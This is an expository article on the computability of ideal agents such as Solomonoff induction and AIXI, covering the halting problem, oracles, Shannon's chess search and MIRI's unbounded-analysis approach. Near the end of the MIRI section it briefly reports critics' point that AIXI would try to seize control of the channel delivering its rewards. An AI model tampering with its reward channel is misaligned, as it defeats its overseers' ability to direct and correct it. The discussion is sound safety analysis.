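# Computable approximations of ideal agents such as AIXI, and solutions that assume an oracle

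## Background: algorithms, oracles and what counts as specifying a solution

An ideal agent is a mathematical description of a reasoner that makes the best possible use of its evidence and has unlimited time to calculate. The best-known examples are Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, and AIXI, a decision-making agent that Marcus Hutter built on top of it in 2000. No computer can run either exactly, so researchers have looked for computable approximations, which are programs that a computer could run and that keep some of the ideal's desirable properties.

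Other theoretical proposals cannot be implemented for a different reason. They depend on getting some quantity or ability right, but nobody has defined what would make it right. The two kinds of proposal can look alike on paper, since both contain symbols that no one can evaluate. Telling them apart takes some computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies what programs can and cannot calculate.

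### Turing machines and the halting problem

Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) described the model of a computer now called a Turing machine. The machine has a finite number of internal conditions and a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol. It scans one square at a time. A fixed table of rules specifies what the machine does for each combination of condition and scanned symbol. It can write or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change its condition. Turing argued that these few operations cover everything a person does when calculating a number on paper. His claim has held up, and a modern laptop, though far faster, can calculate only what a Turing machine with enough tape can.

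The table of rules is a string of symbols, so another machine can read it from a tape. Turing used this to design a universal machine, which takes the table of any other machine and produces the same output as that machine. An ordinary computer is a universal machine with a limited tape, and a program is the input that makes it behave like a particular machine. There are many universal machines, much as there are many programming languages, and a task that needs a short program on one may need a long program on another.

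Some programs eventually halt, and others run for ever. The halting problem is to find a single procedure that takes any program and any input and correctly determines, in finite time, whether the program halts on that input. No such procedure exists. Suppose there were one, called H. We could then write a program Q that takes a program P as input and uses H to determine whether P would halt when given its own text. Q loops for ever if H reports that P would halt, and halts if H reports that P would not. When Q is run on its own text, it therefore loops if H reports that it will halt, and halts if H reports that it will loop. H is wrong about Q in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that H is always correct.

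Hamkins and Nenu (2024) point out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* that Turing's 1936 paper does not contain this argument, although textbooks usually credit it to that paper. Turing designed his machines to run forever, and his central result concerns a strictly harder question, whether a machine prints infinitely many digits. From that result he derived the undecidability of a problem very similar to the halting problem, whether a machine ever prints a given symbol. The self-referential proof appears in Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook, and the name "halting problem" appears in Martin Davis's 1958 textbook. Hamkins and Nenu still think it fair to give Turing qualified credit.

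The theorem rules out only a single procedure that works for all programs. Each individual program still has a correct answer, and many cases are easy. If a program stops, we can watch it stop. If it gets caught in a repeating loop, we can recognise the repetition. The hard cases, as Hamkins and Nenu note, are programs that never stop and never repeat, such as one that searches through larger and larger numbers for something that does not exist.

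### Guesses that settle: three degrees of computability

*It's Time to Think Outside the Computational Box*, by Peter Kugel, gives a simple procedure that solves the halting problem in a weaker sense. The procedure first outputs NO, meaning that the program will never stop. It then simulates the program step by step and outputs YES if the program stops. Its last answer is always correct, because the simulation will reach the stopping point of any program that stops, even if that takes a billion steps, and the initial NO is correct for any program that never stops. A YES is final, but while the output is still NO, the procedure gives no way to tell whether it will change.

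Putnam (1965), in *Trial and error predicates and the solution to a problem of Mostowski*, had studied such procedures forty years earlier. They may change their answer any finite number of times and need not signal that they have finished. Putnam wrote that even after a procedure has given the right answer, "we are never sure that we have the correct answer".

No program can calculate, for every P, a step after which the guess about P no longer changes. If one could, we could decide whether P halts by simulating P up to that step and reading off the guess, which is impossible. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) shows more generally that no procedure can take an arbitrary sequence of guesses that settles and always return a stage after which it has settled.

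Ideal agents use probabilities and expected rewards more than yes-or-no answers, so the definitions must cover functions whose values are real numbers. For example, the function h(P) equals 1 if P halts and 0 if it does not. The guessing procedure's estimates of h(P) start at 0 and change to 1 if P halts.

A function is computable if some program calculates it to any requested precision and then stops. In the standard definition, the program's nth approximation must be within 1/2ⁿ of the true value, so the user always knows how large the error can be. The function h is not computable, because an estimate of h(P) to within 1/4 would be enough to decide whether P halts.

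A function is lower semicomputable if a program can approach it from below with estimates that never fall. The function h is lower semicomputable because an estimate can change from 0 to 1 but never from 1 to 0. For a function that can take any value between 0 and 1, an estimate of 0.3 guarantees only that the true value is somewhere from 0.3 to 1. A function is upper semicomputable if a program can approach it from above with estimates that never rise. An example is 1 − h(P), which equals 1 when P runs for ever.

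A function is limit computable if a program can produce estimates that converge on it, even if they rise and fall along the way. The difference h(P) − h(R) for two programs P and R shows why this looser notion is needed. The estimate starts at 0, goes up by 1 if P stops and goes down by 1 if R stops. It changes at most twice and is correct after its last change, but until then it can be too high or too low, so it doesn't give a bound in a fixed direction. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) formally define a function f as limit computable if there is a computable function φ(x, k) whose values approach f(x) as k grows. They describe φ as an anytime algorithm because it can be stopped at any k to give a preliminary answer. That answer will be close to f(x) if the program has run long enough, but nobody knows whether it has. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*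 (2025) notes that some authors call the same property "approximable".

So a program generates converging estimates in all three cases, and the difference lies in what one knows about the error along the way.

Kugel's interest in these procedures came from the problem of learning from examples. Suppose a machine is shown that 2, 4 and 6 belong to a class and that 1, 3 and 5 do not. "Even numbers" fits the evidence, but so do infinitely many other rules. A procedure that must give its final answer now will be wrong for most of the classes that fit these examples. A better procedure goes down a list of candidate rules, drops each one at its first counterexample, and outputs the first rule that remains. If the right rule is on the list, the procedure will eventually settle on it (or an equivalent one), but it can never confirm that it has done so.

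The procedure requires every rule on the list to always return an answer. A list of all possible programs would include some that run forever on certain inputs, and the procedure could wait forever for a counterexample to one of these. Any attempt to learn by searching through all programs runs into the halting problem in this way.

### Oracle machines and the arithmetical hierarchy

Another way to handle a question that no program can answer is to assume an outside source that answers it. Turing (1939), in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, called this source an oracle and said of its nature only that "it cannot be a machine". He introduced machines that follow an ordinary table of rules, except that in one special internal state their next move depends on the oracle's reply.

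Turing also described the oracle as an "unspecified means" of solving problems, which can be confusing because he left only its workings unspecified. Its answers were fixed, since the questions were exact mathematical ones, each with a definite yes or no answer. The halting oracle, the usual starting point today, correctly determines whether any given program stops. Its answers are also well defined, even though no program can compute them all.

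A machine with a halting oracle can decide the halting problem for ordinary programs. It cannot decide the halting problem for machines equipped with that same oracle, because the argument about Q works unchanged when Q can also consult the oracle. Turing made the corresponding argument for his own machines. Deciding the halting problem for machines with a halting oracle requires a stronger device, which *Hypercomputer* calls a level-2 halting oracle. *Hypercomputer* is an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covered mathematics and AI alignment. The halting problem for machines with a level-2 oracle requires a level-3 oracle, and so on without end.

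The arithmetical hierarchy ranks questions by how many of these layers they need, and the form of a question often shows its rank. "P halts" means that there is a step at which P has stopped. A single "there is", followed by something that a program can check, makes a Σ₁ question (in full, Σ⁰₁). "P runs for ever" means that for every step, P has not stopped by then, and a single "for every" makes a Π₁ question. "P prints infinitely many digits" means that for every number n there is a step by which P has printed n digits. This "for every" followed by a "there is" makes the question Π₂, and its denial is Σ₂. The symbol Δ, with the same numbering, marks questions that can be put in both the Σ form and the Π form. Each level contains all the lower levels.

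| Level | What a machine can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Δ₁ | A program answers and stops | Has P stopped within 1,000 steps? |
| Σ₁ | A program can confirm a yes | Does P ever stop? |
| Π₁ | A program can confirm a no | Does P run for ever? |
| Δ₂ | A program's guesses settle on the answer; a machine with a halting oracle answers and stops | Does P stop while R runs for ever? |
| Σ₂ | A machine with a halting oracle can confirm a yes | Does P print only finitely many digits? |
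| Π₂ | A machine with a halting oracle can confirm a no | Does P print infinitely many digits? |
| Δ₃ | A machine with a level-2 oracle answers and stops | Does P print infinitely many digits while R prints only finitely many? |

The Δ₂ row describes the same problems in two ways, as those where guesses settle on the answer and as those a halting oracle suffices to solve. The two descriptions are equivalent by a classical theorem, the limit lemma, which *On the arithmetical complexity of models* credits to Joseph Shoenfield. Dartmouth's lecture notes *The Limit Lemma* (2022) prove it in two directions. Suppose first that we have guesses that settle. At each stage we ask the halting oracle about a program that searches for the next change in the guess and halts if it finds one. Once the oracle answers that the program will never halt, we know the current guess is right. For the other direction,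 suppose we have a calculation that uses the oracle. We replace each of the oracle's replies with the current guess about whether the program in question halts. A finished calculation consults the oracle only finitely many times, so from some stage on all of those guesses are correct, and so is the result.

A function f is classified in the hierarchy by the question "is f(x) greater than q?", where q is any fraction. The function is lower semicomputable if this question is Σ₁, and limit-computable if it is Δ₂. In results about ideal agents, a problem is often also called "hard" for a level, which means that a program can translate every question at that level into an instance of the problem, so the problem is at least as difficult as any of them.

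Leike and Hutter give special weight to Δ₂ because it is the highest level that an ordinary machine can approximate. Approximating anything above it requires a halting oracle. They conclude that any ideal of a perfect agent ought to be limit computable, since otherwise the model would be useless as a guide to practical research. This is a proposal about what ideals are for rather than a theorem, and one could reply that an ideal may clarify a problem even if no ordinary machine can approximate it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) still uses the same scale for agents that have to learn about one another.

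### Four grades of solution

We can now grade a proposed solution by what it would take to run it.

1. It runs on real computers.
2. It would finish on a finite computer, but one too large to exist.
3. No finite computer would finish it. A program can only approach the answer in the limit, or the solution calls on an oracle whose answers are defined, such as the halting oracle.
4. It rests on an unspecified oracle, a part that returns the right answers by assumption although nothing defines what those answers are.

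Chess programs that beat grandmasters belong to the first grade, and perfect chess by exhaustive search belongs to the second. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2016 Arbital entry, *Unphysically large finite computer*, suggests that clever engineering might get 10^100 computations out of this universe, but that 10^(10^100) would require overcoming proton decay and the second law of thermodynamics. His example of a calculation on this larger scale is AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on time and program length.

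In practice, we can no more run such a calculation than one that needs a halting oracle, but the mathematics is different. Reasoning about infinite cases has its own pitfalls, and Yudkowsky thinks that reducing a problem to a vast but finite one can be an improvement or bring new insight. Solomonoff induction and AIXI belong in the third grade.

The line between the fourth grade and the rest comes from *Unbounded analysis*, another article that Yudkowsky wrote for Arbital. He calls a solution "unbounded" if we know how to solve the problem with unlimited computing power. To test whether such a proposal is an effective specification, a description complete enough to turn into code, he asks "Can I write code yet?" One should be able to produce pseudo-code that would run on an unphysically large computer, with no "otherwise-unspecified Oracle" supplying the thing that needed explaining. A philosopher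 can make a paper look formal by giving an undefined quantity a Greek letter, but a programmer who tries to implement the paper will find no way to calculate that quantity. A subtler version of the same failure is to take a formula that works and add a term for everything it cannot handle, without saying how to calculate the term.

Solomonoff induction would also fail a strict reading of the test, since no finite computer, however large, can compute its exact values. Yudkowsky evidently does not intend this. The article allows that an unbounded analysis may sometimes require more than any finite computer, and Arbital's entry on hypercomputers lists Solomonoff induction and AIXI as examples of illuminating code that only a hypercomputer could run. The test is best read as allowing code to call a halting oracle, because what each call must return is well defined.

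In *MIRI's Approach*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does mathematical research on AI safety, makes the same distinction. He separates open problems that we know how to solve in principle but not in practice from those for which we could not write the program even for a computer the size of Jupiter. Soares argues that people facing the second kind are probably missing some important concept, and are not yet ready to design a practical approximation.

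"Incomputable" and "unspecified" therefore describe different defects, and a proposal can have either one without the other. Turing stated on the first page of his 1936 paper that some numbers can be defined exactly but not computed by any machine. Conversely, a quantity that nobody has defined may turn out to be easy to calculate once somebody defines it. Faster machines, better approximations and a narrower class of programs can all bring us closer to an incomputable target, because the target is defined. None of them helps with an unspecified oracle, which needs a definition. If two people disagree about whether P halts, one of them is wrong, and if P does halt, running it for long enough will show which. If they disagree about the value of an undefined quantity, neither is right or wrong until someone defines it.

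A solution with a good grade may still teach us little. One can specify how to sort a list by trying every possible ordering until one is sorted, but this gives very little help in finding a practical sorting method. Yudkowsky concedes that because nobody can run unbounded code, errors that a test would expose are more likely to survive. He also warns that a specification may leave out the hard part. His example is an agent that wants to build a successor with the same goals and checks the successor by simulating it exactly. This procedure is fully specified, but an agent can only carry it out if it is larger than its successor, and the original puzzle was how an agent could come to trust a successor at least as capable as itself.

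## Chess: exhaustive search compared with an undefined "goodness" of moves

Yudkowsky's main example of a useful unbounded solution is computer chess. Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess. More than a century later, in 1950, Claude Shannon described a program for perfect play. No computer could run it, and it took another 47 years for a machine to beat the world champion in a match.

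### Poe's argument against a chess machine

Baron Kempelen, a Hungarian nobleman, built a chess-playing automaton in 1769, a figure in Turkish dress seated at a large box full of wheels and levers. Poe saw it in Richmond, Virginia, where the showman Johann Maelzel was exhibiting it. In his essay "Maelzel's Chess-Player", which appeared unsigned in the Southern Literary Messenger in April 1836, Poe correctly concluded that a person was hiding in the box. *April 1836 (Texts)* (Pollin, 1997) reprints the essay.

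Part of Poe's case was a general argument about machines. He compared the automaton with Charles Babbage's calculating machine, which could compute and print astronomical tables. In a calculation, Poe argued, each step follows necessarily from the data and the steps before it, so we can imagine gears carrying it out. But "no one move in chess necessarily follows upon any one other". Even if the machine's own moves were fixed in advance, the opponent's free choices would disrupt them. Poe thought this amounted to a mathematical proof that a mind controlled the automaton.

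The rules of chess leave the player a choice, but a machine can follow a further rule that makes the choice. "List the legal moves in a standard order and play the first" is a terrible strategy, but it always selects exactly one move. The opponent's freedom doesn't matter either, because each of the opponent's moves is new data. The machine must be able to do different things depending on an earlier result, which programmers call conditional branching. The machine Poe had in mind lacked this ability, according to History of Information's *Edgar Allan Poe Explains the Operation of von Kempelen's Turk*, and Babbage later designed it into his Analytical Engine. So Poe was wrong about machines in general, though he had a point about the one he knew of.

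Poe also noted that the automaton sometimes lost. He argued that a pure machine would always win, because once someone had found the principle for playing chess, extending it to beat every opponent would be no harder "as regards the principle". This is wrong even in principle if chess is a draw with best play on both sides, since no machine could then beat a perfect opponent. Poe also ignored how much calculation the machine would need.

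### Shannon's program for perfect play

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Shannon called Poe's inference from the lost games a "non sequitur". Shannon, who worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, dated the paper October 1948, presented it in March 1949 and published it a year later.

Apart from the draw for colours, chess involves no luck, and both players can see everything that has happened. Shannon took from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's game theory the result that every position is therefore a forced win for White, a forced win for Black, or a draw with best play. To find out which, one can follow every legal move, every reply to it, every reply to that, and so on until each line of play ends. Every line does end, because fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move make a draw. Shannon put the longest possible game at 6,350 moves. One then works backwards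 from the finished games. In pseudocode:

```
value(P):
    if the game is over in P:
        return +1 if White has won, 0 for a draw, -1 if Black has won
    if it is White's turn:
        return the largest value(Q) among positions Q one legal move away
    otherwise:
        return the smallest value(Q) among positions Q one legal move away
```

White plays a move that leads to the position with the largest value, and Black one that leads to the smallest.

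Shannon estimated how long an exhaustive search of chess would take. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a move by each side gives roughly 10³ possibilities, and a typical game of 40 moves by each side gives 10¹²⁰ lines of play. He wrote that a machine checking one line per microsecond would need "over 10⁹⁰ years" to choose its first move. That bound is correct but far too low, since 10¹²⁰ microseconds is about 10¹⁰⁶ years.

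### Minimax on a small tree

A practical program has to stop searching long before the end of the game and estimate who is ahead. Shannon's illustrative formula gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracts half a point for each weak pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each available move. The position's score is White's total minus Black's.

Suppose White has three possible moves, A, B and C, and Black has three replies to each. The nine scores in the table are invented, but each White move gets the same result as in Shannon's example.

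| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Score if Black replies best |
|---|---|---|
| A | +4, +1, +6 | +1 |
| B | +9, −7, +2 | −7 |
| C | −6, 0, +3 | −6 |

Black wants a low score, so we take the lowest number in each row. White then picks the row where that number is highest, which is A, with +1. Move B could lead to the best position in the table for White, but only if Black makes a mistake. This procedure is called minimax, and for a deeper search we alternate between lowest and highest from the last move back to the first.

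We need only six of the nine scores to choose the same move. Once we know that A guarantees +1, we can drop B as soon as we reach the −7, because Black can hold B to −7 or worse for White whatever the third reply is worth. We can drop C after its first score, −6, for the same reason. This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning, and *Unbounded analysis* lists it among the new insights that came between Shannon and Deep Blue. Because minimax defines the correct answer, we can prove that pruning doesn't change it.

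Shannon described two practical designs. His type A program examines every line to a fixed depth. He calculated that looking three moves ahead for each side would take about 10⁹ evaluations, or more than 16 minutes per move at a microsecond each, and that the program would still play badly. His type B program examines only promising lines and stops only at quiet positions, where no exchange of pieces is under way. Shannon expected it to play a fairly strong game. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, type B was more popular until the 1970s, when faster hardware and better search algorithms made type A programs stronger. Most programs today are closer to type A, with some selectivity.

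IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion, in 1997. This was 47 years after Shannon's paper was published, although MIRI gives the gap as 46.

### A symbol for ideal goodness

Yudkowsky contrasts Shannon with an imaginary theorist who writes a symbol for the ideal goodness of each chess move but never defines it. A programmer who tries to implement the theory writes code that accepts moves and displays the board, but uses random numbers for the goodness of moves as a placeholder for a module she can never write.

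Her unfinished program would already play legal chess, but the missing module would have to handle everything that makes chess difficult. Shannon considered a program like this, which picks legal moves at random, and he could usually checkmate it in four or five moves.

Nobody can calculate value(P) for the opening position either, but we can calculate it for easier ones. For example, the value is +1 if White can give checkmate on this move. In some other games, we can calculate it for every position. Shannon gives a simple rule for Nim, in which players take matches from piles. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one under another, and every column has an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against best play. Piles of 1, 2 and 3 are 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so the player to move loses. A theory that leaves "goodness" undefined gives no answer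 even for these easy cases.

The theorist could adopt Shannon's definition, so that the goodness of a move is the value of the position it leads to. Goodness then takes only three values, for a win, a draw and a loss, and all drawing moves are equally good. Shannon joked that two perfect players would look at the pieces and immediately either resign or agree to a draw. Real players, however, prefer a drawn position in which the opponent is likely to make a mistake. If the theorist meant this by goodness, it is a different quantity, which depends on how the opponent thinks and needs its own definition. Leaving goodness undefined hid the difference between the two.

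Shannon's method passes the "Can I write code yet?" test, since each line of the pseudocode above uses only the rules of chess and comparisons between numbers. The test doesn't require running any code. The programmer got stuck while she was still writing the program, and she could have got stuck much sooner at a whiteboard. Yudkowsky allows that running code sometimes helps. If Poe had built a device that recognised legal moves and then tried to make it choose among them, he might have thought of search.

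### The general argument

Yudkowsky draws a general argument from this case:

1. A program that solves a problem on a real computer would also solve it on an unlimited one, so every bounded solution is also an unbounded solution.
2. Anyone who has no unbounded solution therefore has no bounded solution.
3. Anyone who could not solve a problem even with unlimited computing power is "in some sense confused" about the work it requires.

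The first premise is true as long as the problem stays the same. Deep Blue solved the problem of beating Kasparov, and would also solve it on a bigger computer, but it does not solve perfect chess on any computer. So people can succeed at a modest version of a problem without an unbounded solution to the ambitious version. Shannon mentions a machine that Torres y Quevedo built in 1914, which could force checkmate with a king and rook against a lone king by following explicit rules. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) goes too far in claiming that designers of practical chess algorithms first need a description of the problem in terms of trees and backtracking. Its next claim, that it would be hard to justify confidence in a chess heuristic without those concepts, is easier to defend.

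Step 2 follows from step 1, but it doesn't establish which kind of solution to look for first. Someone who has neither kind might find a bounded solution directly, and would then have both. Whether it is quicker to start with the unbounded problem depends on how research works, which we can't determine by logic alone.

The third premise has exceptions. No program solves the halting problem, yet we understand what the problem is and why no program solves it. This exception disappears if we let the pseudocode call a halting oracle. In other cases we lack facts rather than understanding. For example, no computer, however large, can recognise a stranger's handwriting without a sample of it. Neither exception applies to Poe. He knew the rules of chess, and a faster calculating machine would not have helped him, because he did not know what it should calculate. Yudkowsky attributes Shannon's advantage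 mostly to the theory of computation that Turing, Alonzo Church and others had developed in the meantime.

### Giant lookup tables

An unbounded solution can be trivial. Shannon mentions a second way to play perfect chess, a "dictionary" that lists the correct move for each of the roughly 10⁴³ possible positions. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, describes a similar table for conversation. He assumes that two people would exchange at most 10²⁰ bits before one was convinced that the other was conscious. A table could then pair every possible conversation so far with what a particular person would do next. The table would not fit in the observable universe, but it is finite, so a program that passes for a person in conversation exists. If such a table counts as an unbounded solution, the existence of an unbounded solution seems to tell us very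 little.

A program can exist without anyone knowing how to write it. For example, if one program prints "yes" and another prints "no", one of them correctly answers whether White can force a win from the opening position. It runs in an instant, but we don't know which one it is. Similarly, Aaronson uses his table to show that computability theory cannot rule out a machine that converses like a person, but nobody knows how to write the code that would fill the table in. Shannon did say how to fill in his dictionary, either by running the exhaustive search for each position or by asking a chess master, in which case the dictionary will contain the master's mistakes. Describing a table's entries only as "the right moves" leaves the goodness of a move undefined.

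### The objection from efficiency

Aaronson's more serious objection in the essay is that almost every problem we want to solve is computable, so the important question is which ones we can solve efficiently. His field, computational complexity theory, studies how the time and memory a problem requires grow with its size.

One of his examples comes from a letter that Kurt Gödel wrote to von Neumann in 1956. Gödel asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols. An unbounded solution is obvious, since we can check all 2ⁿ strings of n bits. All the difficulty is in making the search efficient, because for n = 1,000 the universe would decay into black holes and radiation before it finished. Gödel wanted to know whether some method needs only about n or n² steps. If we allow any fixed power of n, his question becomes the P versus NP problem,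 which is still open.

Aaronson also questions whether having an unbounded solution amounts to knowing the answer. In 2011 the largest known prime number was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. The phrase "the first prime larger than that" picks out exactly one number, and a simple program is guaranteed to find it, but no mathematician would call it a known prime. Aaronson suggests that the difference is efficiency, because we have a fast method for writing out the digits of the first number but no provably fast method for the second. By this standard, describing an exhaustive search did not mean that Shannon knew how to play perfect chess.

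None of this contradicts the three steps above, which claim only that an unbounded solution is necessary. We also need to know what answers a faster method must give before we can ask for one. Gödel's question makes sense because the rules for checking a proof were already exact. Still, the objection limits what we can expect to learn from an unbounded solution. Shannon cites an experiment in which the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess masters to think aloud. In one position, a master examined sixteen lines of play and 44 positions in all. We can't learn from exhaustive search how the master chose those sixteen lines.

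The same could be true of intelligence in general. The philosopher John Searle argued that a program could pass a conversation test without understanding anything. Some critics replied that this is plausible for a giant lookup table, but that a compact and efficient program would need abstract concepts and the ability to learn and reason. Aaronson finds this reply extremely interesting but is reluctant to endorse it. If it is correct, a program with unlimited computing power could do without much of the abstraction, learning and reasoning that we wanted to understand.

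The 47 years between Shannon's paper and Deep Blue support the same conclusion. Programmers could not tell from Shannon's ideal whether to search selectively or exhaustively, and for two decades most of them favoured selective search, which later fell behind. But the practical designs in his paper used the ideal's game tree and its method of working backwards, and later programs kept both through every change of method. We can't know how long chess programs would have taken to develop without them. Chess was also an unusually favourable case. Shannon chose it partly because its rules define both the legal moves and the goal, so he didn't have to define winning himself.

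### Methods that work without a theory, and MIRI's reasons

People often build things that work before they can explain them. MIRI conceded this in 2015, noting that researchers were improving neural networks without a theory of why they worked so well. It also wrote that natural-language processing was "nowhere near 'solved'" in practice. Trained neural networks have since learned to converse fluently, and no such theory came first. This shows that people can obtain a solution while still confused about how it works. They need only a training procedure and a way to score the results. This is consistent with the first premise, because a trained network that works is a solution on any computer.

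MIRI's argument is mainly about safety. It cites a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the resulting circuits used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio antenna and amplified a signal from a nearby computer instead of producing its own. The circuit would have failed in a room without computers, and a simulation that left out radio waves would not have revealed the problem. MIRI argues that for a machine more intelligent than people, such surprises could be too dangerous to discover by trial and error, so designers need to understand in advance why the system should work. Soares and Fallenstein also grant that application has often come before theory, and limit their claim to systems whose mistakes can kill people.

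MIRI therefore looks for problems that would remain unsolved "even if the challenge were far simpler", for example with unlimited computing power and a very simple goal. It expects the resulting concepts to be useful whatever design engineers eventually choose, just as probability theory is useful to people who never build a perfect reasoner. It cites as precedents the work of Turing and Church on computation, Andrey Kolmogorov on probability, and Shannon on chess. These are all successes picked in hindsight, and MIRI does not count the foundational programmes that failed.

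In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, asked twelve anonymous experts to review three of MIRI's papers. One complained that an algorithm that searches through all proofs takes exponential time. Another expected real AI systems to rely on heuristics, so that MIRI's problems with formal proof would not arise. Soares (2016) replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms, and that heuristics which approximate something unworkable probably won't work well either. That is plausible, but an approximation can also have advantages that the ideal lacks. Shannon's rough scores of chess positions, unlike the exact values, distinguish an easy win from a difficult one.

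Yudkowsky also argues that unbounded analysis is useful even if nobody ever builds an approximation, because an exact specification makes it possible to settle arguments. For example, when critics pointed out that AIXI would try to seize control of the channel that delivers its rewards, nobody could reply that they had meant something else, because Hutter had defined the agent completely.

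## Solomonoff induction: approached in the limit, never computed

AIXI uses Solomonoff induction to make predictions, and most questions about AIXI's computability arise there in a simpler form. The task is to predict the next digit of a sequence of 0s and 1s from the digits so far. We don't know the rule that produces the data, so Solomonoff's method searches through all possible rules, written as programs.

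### The Solomonoff prior

Take a universal machine that reads its input one bit at a time and prints output bits that it can never erase. Now feed it coin flips instead of a program that somebody wrote. The Solomonoff prior M(x) is the chance that the output begins with the string x. Any particular program p comes up with probability 2^(−|p|), where |p| is its length in bits, so

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

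"Minimal" means that the machine finishes printing x only after it has read the last bit of p. Without this condition, we would count the same coin flips again for every longer program that starts with p. A 10-bit program adds about a thousandth to M(x) and a 20-bit program about a millionth, so strings that short programs can produce get the highest probabilities. After we see x, the probability that the next digit is 1 is M(1 | x) = M(x1)/M(x).

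Solomonoff's 1964 presentation was not fully rigorous. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) credits Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, with working out the precise framework around 1970.

### Dominance

Suppose the digits come from a source that produces each string x with probability ν(x). The source could be a biased coin, or a fixed rule that leaves nothing to chance. If ν is computable, some machine turns coin flips into output with exactly these probabilities. The universal machine can imitate that machine once it has read a code for it. Let the code be c bits long. Random flips begin with this code with probability 2^(−c), so

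M(x) ≥ 2^(−c) · ν(x) for every string x.

This property, called dominance, means that M never gives a string much less probability than ν does. It holds for every computable source, and more generally for every lower semicomputable semimeasure.

A standard way to score a predictor is its log loss. If it gave probability q to the digit that then appears, it loses −log₂ q bits. That is nothing if it was certain, 1 bit if q was 1/2, and about 6.6 bits if q was 1/100. Adding up the losses amounts to multiplying the probabilities, so the total loss of M on the string x is −log₂ M(x). Taking logarithms of the dominance inequality gives

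−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ ν(x) + c.

So M's total loss is at most c bits more than that of a predictor that uses ν. If c is 100, M loses at most 100 bits more, even after a billion digits. This holds for every sequence, whether or not it came from ν.

If the source is a fixed rule, ν gives its sequence probability 1 and has zero loss, so M's total loss over the infinite sequence is at most c bits. The individual losses must therefore shrink to zero, so the probability M gives to the correct next digit tends to 1. Each time M gives the correct digit a probability of 1/2 or less, its loss is at least one bit, so this can happen at most c times.

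If the source is random, the expected extra loss at each step is at least the squared Hellinger distance (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) between M's probabilities and the true ones. The expected total of these squared distances is therefore also finite, and M's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. A bound in Hutter and Muchnik's *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences* implies that the expected number of times the squared distance is at least ε is no more than c·ln 2/ε. For c = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is about 6,900 times. When the true probability is 1/2, a squared distance of 0.01 corresponds to a prediction of about 0.4 or 0.6. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) quotes a similar result for wrong guesses. If someone who knew the source would make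 E errors, Solomonoff induction is expected to make E plus a number of the order of √E.

Convergence with probability 1 allows exceptions. For a fair coin, Hutter and Muchnik constructed a version of M and a sequence that passes every computable test of randomness. On that sequence, M's predictions keep returning to 2/3 or more instead of converging to 1/2.

As Sterkenburg points out, the argument above used only the fact that every source has some positive weight. M also gives short programs more weight, which is why people often describe it as a formal version of Occam's razor. Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains anything here that dominance does not. He notes that one can define the same family of priors without fair coin flips, which removes the link between probability and program length. The lengths do matter for speed, since M learns a source with a small c quickly. But c depends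 on the choice of universal machine, and a rule with a short code on one machine can have a code of a million bits on another.

### Running all programs in turn

The sum that defines M(x) has infinitely many terms, and no general method can tell us which programs will ever print x. We can still approach it. The following function gives the kth estimate:

```
estimate(x, k):
    total = 0
    for every program p of at most k bits:
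        run p for k steps
        if it has printed x, and finished x only after reading all of p:
            total = total + 2^(-length of p)
    return total
```

The estimates never fall as k grows, because the machine cannot erase what it has printed. They eventually include every program that contributes to M(x), so they converge to M(x) from below. This makes M(x) lower semicomputable.

The predictions behave differently. A toy machine with only four programs that print anything is enough to see why.

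| Program | Code | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 00 | 1/4 | 0s for ever, starting at once |
| B | 010 | 1/8 | 010101..., starting after 1,000 steps |
| C | 011 | 1/8 | a single 0 at once, then nothing |
| D | 100 | 1/8 | 0s for ever, starting after 10,000 steps |

Suppose we have seen one digit, a 0, and want the probability that the next is a 1. That probability is M(01)/M(0), and we estimate it by running all four programs side by side.

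| Steps so far | Estimate of M(0) | Estimate of M(01) | Estimated chance of 1 after 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3/8 (A, C) | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 1/2 (A, B, C) | 1/8 (B) | 1/4 |
| 20,000 | 5/8 (A, B, C, D) | 1/8 (B) | 1/5 |

The estimates of M(0) and M(01) only go up, but the ratio M(01)/M(0) can rise or fall, because it rises with the numerator and falls with the denominator. With this machine, we can read the final answer off the list of programs. With a universal machine, someone who has the estimate 1/4 doesn't know whether it will later rise, fall or stay the same. The ratio still converges because both estimates converge and M(0) is not zero, so the predictions are limit computable.

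The toy machine also shows why M is only a semimeasure. M(0) is 5/8, while M(00) is 3/8 and M(01) is 1/8. The missing 1/8 is the weight of C, which prints a 0 and then nothing more. After a 0, the predictions are 3/5 for another 0 and 1/5 for a 1, and the remaining 1/5 goes to neither. We can't fix this by leaving out the programs that stop printing, because on a universal machine, we can never be sure that a program that has stopped won't print again.

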